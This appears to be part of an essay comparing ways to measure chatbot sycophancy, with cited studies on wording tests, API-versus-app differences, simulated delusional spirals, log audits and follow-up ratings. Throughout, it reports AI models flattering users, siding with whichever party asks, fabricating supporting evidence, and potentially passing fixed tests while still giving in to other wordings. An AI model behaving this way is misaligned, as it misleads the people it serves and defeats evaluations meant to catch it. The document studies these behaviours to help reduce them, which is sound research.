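A company could ask a small random sample of users about their welfare every week, since it can't survey them retroactively. It would then have a baseline for any release or rollback, including those it hadn't expected to cause trouble. Users would have to agree to answer, but the survey would expose no one to a worse model.

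### Scripted tests

Scripted tests, like OpenAI's offline evaluations, score a model's replies to prepared messages. No users take part, so the messages can describe situations that would be dangerous to test on people.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh varied how each question ended, because adding "right?" shows which answer the user wants without giving any new reason for it. Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a model's own preference for one cat name over another would cancel out. The table shows how often models said yes, on average.

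| Wording | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With the wording in the top row, newer models were generally less susceptible to an added "right?" than older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often when the user added it, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Someone who ran only this comparison might conclude that companies had largely eliminated sycophancy.

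But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often, by 24 points on average. These included the models that most strongly resisted "right?", although both messages reveal the same preference. The models seem to resist particular wording more than they resist pleasing the user. Parikh warns that if companies trained their models on requests like these, the models would pass a fixed test while still giving in to other wordings. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing new questions for each release.

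The test costs about a dollar per model, but it measures only agreement. None of the 20 decisions has a correct answer, so agreeing with the user might serve her well, and a "no" might be a refusal to choose. The test also doesn't measure whether people like the replies, so a company can't use it to learn whether its approval metrics reward those replies.

Scripted tests can also examine the wrong product. Researchers usually reach models through an application programming interface (API), a connection meant for software developers, while most people use an app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96 percent of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. They then sent the same Reddit posts about personal conflicts to four chatbots both ways, and collected 57,000 replies. Across four kinds of social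 sycophancy, the replies counted as sycophantic this often:

| Chatbot | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

One of the four kinds, moral sycophancy, means telling each side of the same quarrel that it is in the right. DeepSeek did this in 82.3 percent of quarrels through the API but 43 percent in its app. Klem and Peters suspect that hidden instructions in the apps explain some of the differences, though their study couldn't test this. The scores may count some appropriate sympathy as sycophancy, because they include replies that validate the user's feelings or soften criticism.

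### Simulated users

Researchers can also simulate the user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used equations to study whether flattery could lead even a perfectly rational person into a delusion.

Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50 percent sure. In each of the conversation's 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth and is otherwise misleading. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence. She takes each report at face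 value and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" when the user becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false claim. Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To reach odds of 99 to 1, misleading reports must outnumber accurate ones by 12, since 1.5¹¹ is only 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 percent. With a chatbot that is sycophantic in every reply, it happens in half the simulations, because the reports contain no information about the truth and she ends up convinced of whatever she said first.

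Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem. When the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her misleading evidence 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only real evidence can do so 64 percent of the time, because it has two pieces to choose from and fails only when both support the truth (1 − 0.6² = 0.64).

Warning the user also helps only partly. Simulated users spiral much less often when they know that the chatbot may flatter them. But when 10 to 50 percent of the replies are sycophantic, they still spiral more often than they would with an impartial chatbot. At 60 percent and above, the rate of spiraling falls because flattery that frequent is easy to spot. A more sycophantic model could therefore be less dangerous to a wary user than a moderately sycophantic one, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating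 from a reversed test.

The simulation shows that flattery can cause delusions even in a fully rational user, but not how often this happens to real people. The 50 percent figure applies only to a chatbot that always flatters and a user with no other source of information, and the researchers chose the other numbers more or less arbitrarily. A real person can ask a doctor or stop believing the chatbot.

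Other researchers use a second chatbot to play the user. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2 play people caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT app by hand, 20 per conversation. The researchers found about three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, though even GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

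Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the app. Klem and Peters found the opposite pattern in a newer ChatGPT model, so researchers can't adjust API results by a fixed amount to estimate behaviour in the app. Results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour through the API. By October, the model with the same name, given the same opening messages, showed far more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour. Outsiders who want to compare a model before and after a change may not know when the company made it.

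The simulated users were sometimes hard to believe. One kept typing as it said it had called a crisis line, then was in an ambulance, then had reached the hospital. Kirgis and colleagues didn't calibrate Kimi K2 against real conversations, and they switched off ChatGPT's memory between conversations. Their results are useful for comparing models under pressure, but not for estimating how ChatGPT treats the average user.

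### Auditing logged conversations

A company can avoid unrealistic users by examining conversations that have already taken place. Anthropic did this in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which found Claude to be sycophantic in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Software picked out about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

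The overall rate of sycophancy was only 9 percent. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones, or about 1,100 conversations. Anthropic therefore concentrated its training on relationships, although the rate of sycophancy was higher in conversations about spirituality.

In the same audit, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9 percent of the others. This doesn't prove that pushing back causes sycophancy, because people might push back more often in the conversations where frank advice is hardest to give. Engineers could check by running the same conversation with and without the user's objection.

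An automated judge makes mistakes, and they matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose that the judge catches 80 percent of sycophantic conversations but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The true rate is then

(observed rate − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

An observed rate of 9 percent would mean a true rate of about 5 percent, while an observed 25 percent would mean about 27 percent. The error rates behind these estimates are invented, but they show why the figure for relationships is more reliable than the overall one. The judge was also a Claude model grading other Claude models, so it might overlook the kind of flattery it would produce itself. Parikh used no AI judge for a similar reason.

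Anthropic tested its newer models by giving them the beginnings of old conversations in which Claude had flattered the user, then having them continue as if they had written the earlier replies. This test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with their previous replies. But all the conversations came from users who had pressed the feedback button and may not be typical.

A log audit also covers only the conversation itself. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

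Log audits expose no one to a worse model, but they raise questions about privacy and consent. People wrote the logged messages to get help, and few would expect them to become research data, even if a privacy policy allows it. Anthropic used software to sort and grade the conversations. Its staff checked some of the grades by hand, but only in conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Those users may not have realised that rating one reply shares the whole conversation.

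Conversations about relationships also contain other people's private information. A husband whose wife asks Claude about his drinking has never accepted Anthropic's terms and can't opt out. Sorting people's messages by topic can also create sensitive data, since a label such as "spirituality" may hint at someone's religion.

If researchers protect privacy by looking only at totals, they can't help a user whose conversation suggests she is in danger. The company needs a separate safety system for that, with its own rules about when a human may read users' conversations.

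Asking everyone's permission before an audit would probably bias the results, because people with the most private troubles would be most likely to refuse. An ethics board could waive consent more easily for an audit than for a deliberate exposure test, because an audit doesn't change anyone's chatbot and its main risk is a leak of private information. The company could still tell users plainly that it does this kind of research, offer an opt-out that covers research as well as training, and delete the labels after counting them.

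### Asking again when the results are in

A user usually rates a reply before she knows whether the advice was any good. The company could ask her again a month or a year later, once she has taken the job or had the difficult conversation with her sister. Anthropic suggests a similar approach, using its interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, to follow up with people who have received guidance from Claude and learn about real-world outcomes.

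The second rating is most useful when the company has already assigned people to models at random, as it does in routine tests. Suppose 82 percent of people approve of one model's advice immediately and 70 percent still approve a month later, while approval of another model's advice falls from 80 percent to 78. The first model's approval rate starts two points higher but is eight points lower after a month, as one would expect if flattery had raised its initial ratings. Bad luck can also make advice turn out badly, but it should affect both groups about equally.

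Without random assignment, a drop in approval shows that people were too pleased with the advice at first, but it doesn't show why. They may have asked about harder problems, or the job market may have collapsed.

Flattery can bias delayed ratings as it biases welfare surveys, so the company should first ask about facts, such as whether a user who took a new job is still in it and whether anyone had advised her against taking it. People also tend to judge advice by how things turned out. A user whose chatbot sensibly warned her against a risky investment may rate that advice lower if the price later doubles.

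The follow-up can intrude on people's lives. A message asking how the divorce went could appear on a phone that the user's husband can see. The company should ask at the end of the original conversation whether it may get in touch later, and keep the topic out of the follow-up message. The request doesn't reveal which model she has, so it shouldn't distort her first rating much if she gives it before being asked.

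### Experts and early-access volunteers

Experts can catch problems that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o in April 2025. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it later worked with more than 170 outside mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and that the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI would still need evidence from users to show that meeting those standards leaves people better off.

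Experts can miss rare problems because they can read only a limited number of replies. If a serious problem appears in one reply in 1,000, someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen replies has a 63 percent chance of seeing it. If it appears in one reply in 10,000, the chance falls below 10 percent. Experts do better when they deliberately try to provoke the problem, for example by writing to the chatbot as a manic patient might, but then they can't estimate how common it is.

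Careful readers also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade each conversation, and their scores for particular behaviours correlated at only 0.41 (1 would mean perfect agreement). The assistants were mostly undergraduates, and clinicians might agree more. A company could get more from its experts by showing them pairs of replies without saying which model wrote each, and recording their verdicts before anyone sees the A/B results. Managers would then find it harder to dismiss a warning as a vague impression.

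Expert testing is of little use if the company can ignore it, so its value depends largely on whether OpenAI keeps its promise to let testers' concerns block a launch.

Opt-in early access, which OpenAI has planned for some models, is more realistic than expert testing because volunteers bring their own problems to the chatbot. But it may expose them to a worse model, so the company should warn them of any known concern before they join, as it should with a standing panel.

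Early access can also repeat the mistake of April 2025, because volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else. If OpenAI only asked them whether they liked the new model, it would again be measuring approval, this time among people who are probably more enthusiastic about new models than most. It would learn more by randomly keeping half the volunteers on the current model and asking both groups, some weeks later, how their decisions had turned out.

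### The methods compared

In the table, causal strength means how well a method can show that flattery affects how people fare. Added exposure covers only sycophancy that people wouldn't otherwise have encountered. The top row is for comparison.

| Method | Causal strength | Realism | Added exposure | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert deliberate exposure test | High | High | Yes, without warning | Informed consent, which secrecy rules out |
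| Reversed test | High, up to the present level of sycophancy | High | None | Notice, a way to switch back, and agreement to surveys |
| Before-and-after comparison | Moderate at best | High | None beyond the release itself | Agreement to any surveys |
| Scripted test | None for users; high for how wording affects replies | Low, but better in the app than through the API | None | None |
| Simulated users | None for real users | Low to moderate | None | None, unless built from real conversations |
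| Log audit | Low | High for replies; no view of what follows | None | Clear notice and an opt-out |
| Delayed ratings | High in a randomized test, otherwise low | High | None beyond the test they are added to | Agreement to the follow-up |
| Expert testing | Low | Low to moderate | Experts only | Agreement as part of the job |
| Opt-in early access | Low without a control group; high with a random one | High for volunteers | Possible, for volunteers | Informed opt-in that mentions known concerns |
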